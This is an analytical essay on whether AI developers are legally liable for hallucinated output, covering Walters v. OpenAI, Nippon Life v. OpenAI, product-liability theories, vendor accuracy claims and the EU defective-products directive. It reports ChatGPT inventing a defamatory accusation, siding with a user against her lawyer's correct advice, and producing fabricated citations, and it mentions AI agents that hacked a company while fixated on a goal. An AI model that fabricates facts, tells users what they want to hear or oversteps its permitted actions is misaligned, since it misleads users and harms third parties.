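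Riehl knew more than an ordinary reader would. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that he sat on the foundation's board and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who specializes in reputation cases, lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

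The disclaimers mattered to whether ChatGPT's accusation was defamatory. A statement is defamatory only if it communicates something as fact, and Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He also knew from experience that it gave "flat-out fictional responses". Cason therefore treated the warnings as evidence of how he would have read the accusation, not as a waiver of Walters's rights, which Riehl had no power to give up.

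Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would hallucinate. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, or liability without fault, because no amount of care could have protected the company. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to avoid errors were "industry-leading", and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

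AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, defends the ruling because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The part about fault does encourage this, since OpenAI benefited from having worked on the problem. But the part about disclaimers could weaken the incentive to reduce errors, because developers would have no legal reason to do more than warn users if a warning were enough to defeat a claim. Eric Goldman's blog similarly argues that such claims could never succeed if these disclaimers were sufficient.

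The Walters ruling is a poor guide to cases about fabricated citations. Riehl disbelieved the output he received, whereas Schwartz believed his and put it in a brief. A better-prepared plaintiff could also supply the evidence that Walters lacked, for example by showing that a competing product looks up each citation before displaying it. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will matter as much as people come to trust AI more. She thinks an English court might also reject a claim like Walters's, but perhaps because the harm was not serious enough.

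A developer would have a weaker defense if it had been told about a particular falsehood. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that defamation law covers people who "continue" to publish a statement with the required state of mind, and argues that a defective design could also make a model's creator liable. If Walters had reported the accusation and ChatGPT had kept repeating it to other users for months, OpenAI could not have relied so easily on its general efforts.

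### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 the Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over documents a litigant drafted with ChatGPT. According to Nippon, the litigant, Graciela Dela Torre, settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed away the right to reopen it. When she asked a year later about reopening it, her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was.

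Dela Torre then fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. According to the complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit. Kalish puts the alleged total for both cases at more than 60 filings, including one with a fabricated citation. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

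Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practicing law without a license. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Both sides had filed their briefs by October 9, and no ruling appears to have become public since.

OpenAI argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it. It told the court that whether she made proper arguments was "a question of her actions", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT has no knowledge or intent and so could not have knowingly helped her break an agreement.

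Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its tool. It alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked another company. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's help with legal work and call it a program that predicts words, since a legal textbook is also useful and has no intentions. Kalish disagrees and thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too." OpenAI's real difficulty is that a company can know things about its product that the product does not. But knowing that some users file hopeless motions is very different from intending that Dela Torre break this settlement. A report on agents in a different incident is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions here.

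The licensing claim may fail because of the law Nippon chose. Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. If the judge rejects the claim on that ground, the ruling will not establish whether developers owe anyone a duty of care.

The case also has less to do with invented sources than its publicity suggests. If every citation had been accurate, Dela Torre would still have been trying to reopen a case she had agreed to end, and Nippon would still have had to reply. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* calls this a design problem rather than a hallucination problem. It proposes that systems refuse to draw conclusions about a particular user's legal situation, and state which court's rules they lack information about.

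The second proposal would take little away from users. The first would have stopped ChatGPT from judging the lawyer's advice, but it would also stop it from telling a tenant that her landlord's notice looks invalid. A better rule would let the model discuss her situation but require it to state clearly when a signed release or a deadline probably rules out her claim.

### Which legal theory fits

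A user who sues a developer for **negligence** has to show that the developer owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss. The three premises above help with the duty and the lack of care, but the type of loss is a bigger obstacle. American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as a fine, an opponent's legal bill or a lost grant, without an injury or damage to property. By contrast, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He alleges a bodily injury, so this obstacle does not arise.

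**Negligent misrepresentation** is an exception to that reluctance. It covers businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide others in their business, which describes the provider of a legal research tool quite well. But the user must have been justified in relying on the information. A lawyer has a duty to check citations and has seen a warning to do so, so a court could easily find the reliance unjustified. A self-represented litigant has a better excuse for relying on the tool, but may not count as using it for business.

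A claimant alleging a product defect does not have to prove what the developer knew or intended. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Automatic citation lookup could plausibly be such a design. Stanford Law School argues that this theory suits *Nippon Life* best, although it concedes that no court has yet applied it to a generative AI system in this context. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product liability claims about an algorithm's design go forward.

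The claimant would also have to persuade a court that a chatbot's false answer is a product defect, not just false information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that software that fails to work as its designers intended might be similar to the charts. A chatbot is software, but its answers read like text from a book. Even if a court called it a product, the limits on claims for purely financial loss would usually still apply.

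Failure to warn is the weakest claim for most users because developers do warn them. A user could still argue that the warning was inadequate. People soon stop noticing a line at the bottom of every answer, but most would pause if they saw a note saying "no matching case found" beside a citation.

### What vendors told lawyers

Claims of deceptive marketing depend on what a company promised, so they are strongest against the vendors that sold legal tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected some of these promises in *Hallucination-Free?*. Lexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

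The researchers wrote over 200 legal questions, registered them before running the tests, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools from Lexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI answered the most questions accurately, at 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

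All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the test, so searching a legal database does help, but the vendors were wrong to suggest that it solved the problem. Lexis's promise may have been literally true, depending on what it meant by "linked". In one example, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion decision *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A link to *Casey* would have led to a real case, but the answer still misstated the law. A busy lawyer would probably have taken "hallucination-free" to mean more than that the link worked.

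These versions are now out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, and all four scored higher than a group of lawyers. The test did not include the Lexis and Thomson Reuters tools, so it does not show how much they have improved. Steven Howe's brief in *United States v. Farris*, which contained false quotations, began as a CoCounsel draft.

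The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against one seller of legal AI. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the work of a human lawyer. A final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer.

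The order punished an untested claim rather than a particular false answer. This makes the theory practical, because a regulator does not have to prove which sentence a model invented or that a user was right to trust it. State officials can bring similar cases. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

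This theory is weak because a company can avoid liability by promising less. OpenAI already tells users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon argues that publicity about ChatGPT passing the bar exam led Dela Torre to trust it as a lawyer, but a true statement about an exam is harder to challenge than a claim that a product is "hallucination-free". A subscription refund would also do little for a lawyer who had lost a case.

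### The new European directive

The European Union has revised its rules on defective products to make clear that they cover software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless the company later modifies it substantially.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name. If a vendor builds a defective model into its product, the injured person can claim from both the vendor and the developer.

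Several of its provisions counter developers' usual objections. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a user's lack of concentration. A contract cannot exclude liability to an injured person. If an AI system's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may have to show only that a defect is likely.

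But the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Purely financial losses do not create liability on their own.

A lawyer's fine, the opponent's fees and a lost grant therefore fall outside it. A university that loses a grant could not claim, both because it is not a natural person and because its loss is financial. A litigant who loses her savings because of a fabricated case could not claim them either. If the defeat caused a medically recognized depression, she could try to claim for the illness and the resulting loss of income, but she would have to prove that a defect in the model caused the depression.

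ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents that handle money. It reports that JPMorgan's terms leave the customer responsible for losses caused by the bank's AI agent. The directive's ban on such terms would not help that customer, because the directive does not cover lost money.

An invented medical source could be different. Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool for the safe dose of a drug, the tool cites a trial that never took place, and the patient is harmed. The patient's injury is covered, and the doctor's failure to check would not reduce what the tool's manufacturer owed the patient. If the patient had consulted the tool himself, a court could reduce his compensation because of his own carelessness.

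Even that patient might lose, because the directive, like the court in *Winter*, does not count information as a product, and it gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. An AI system is a product under the directive, but its answer about the dose looks a lot like information. The text does not settle whether a false answer is a failure of the software. A court could treat it as one, which seems the better reading, since otherwise the directive would hardly cover chatbots at all.

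The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, partly by giving claimants access to evidence about risky AI systems. It could have helped claimants recover some financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

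The idea has since returned. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued for a new approach in an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers are divided, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in a house. It is a fair point that innovation doesn't excuse harm, but existing product rules already cover exploding chargers, so a new law would matter more for people who lose money or a court case.

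### Possible duties

Developers could owe anything from a warning to compensation. The same duty can affect a lawyer and a self-represented litigant quite differently.

| Duty, from weakest to strongest | Lawyer | Self-represented litigant |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users that sources may be false | Learns little, and finds it harder to plead ignorance | May learn of the risk, but not how to check |
| Publish error rates | Can compare tools before buying one | Is unlikely to see them |
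| Look up every citation by default | Saves some time, but must still read the cases | Avoids most nonexistent cases |
| Keep logs of what the tool produced | Can show where an error arose, but may expose a client's secrets | Can show an honest mistake |
| Pay for the harm | Has less reason to check | Could recover a loss they cannot afford |

Warnings are easy to add, and most developers already give them. On their own, they mostly shift responsibility to the user. A judge can treat an on-screen warning as evidence that a lawyer knew the risk, which may turn a finding of negligence into one of recklessness. That is fair to the lawyer, but it doesn't make later briefs more accurate.

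If developers published error rates for citations, claimants would have the standard of comparison that Walters lacked. Voluntary publication would probably not work, because a company that published honest figures might lose customers to one that published none. A regulator could require all developers above a certain size to run the same test.

Looking up citations by default offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. It would mainly help people who now check nothing. A careful lawyer would save only the time spent on lookups, which is short compared with the time spent reading. A false alarm would do little harm because the user would see it before anyone else and could search for the case, whereas a false alarm in a court's own software might lead a judge to suspect an honest lawyer.

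The developer would need to pay for access to a good legal database, and the database itself must not contain fakes. Westlaw and Lexis have already solved part of the problem of fakes. UNC Law Library reports that both now leave fake citations unlinked and put a notice on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. In June 2026 Lexis had marked 889 such decisions and Westlaw 797. A chatbot's lookup could use those notices to avoid treating a discussion of a fake case as proof that the case exists.

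Logs would help settle disputes about where a false source came from, such as the Norwegian case in which nobody could establish how six references had gone wrong. *Acting with AI* proposes making the interaction record the main evidence in deciding who was at fault. Under the European directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

The danger is that an opponent might obtain the logs. Stanford Law School compares two American rulings from February 10, 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had created on his own initiative with the consumer version of Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another judge protected a woman's ChatGPT materials because she was acting as her own lawyer. A client who consults a chatbot without telling their lawyer may therefore have less protection than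 someone who has no lawyer. Logs should stay under the user's control unless a court orders otherwise.

Compensation would give developers the strongest reason to reduce errors, but its cost depends on how often harm occurs. If a subscription costs $240 a year and one subscriber in 10,000 causes a loss of $50,000, the developer could cover the losses for $5 per subscriber. If one in 200 did, the developer would need $250 per subscriber, which is more than the subscription price. Many self-represented litigants use free versions, which bring in no subscription revenue to cover their losses.

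Lawyers have the weakest claim to compensation. They charge clients for their judgment, can insure themselves, and agreed to check when they signed. Paying their fines would also defeat part of the fines' purpose. A vendor that promised "hallucination-free" research should still refund the lawyer who believed it, and perhaps contribute to the innocent client's loss.

Self-represented litigants have a better claim against the developer, and so do their opponents, who never chose to use the tool. A court can order the litigant to pay the opponent's costs, but many litigants have no money. One compromise would make the developer pay those costs only if the litigant could not and the developer had skipped a cheap precaution that would have prevented them. An opponent who spent $2,000 exposing five nonexistent cases could then recover it from a developer that had not checked whether the cases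 existed. Nippon would recover very little under that rule, because most of its costs came from a case that Dela Torre had already agreed to end.
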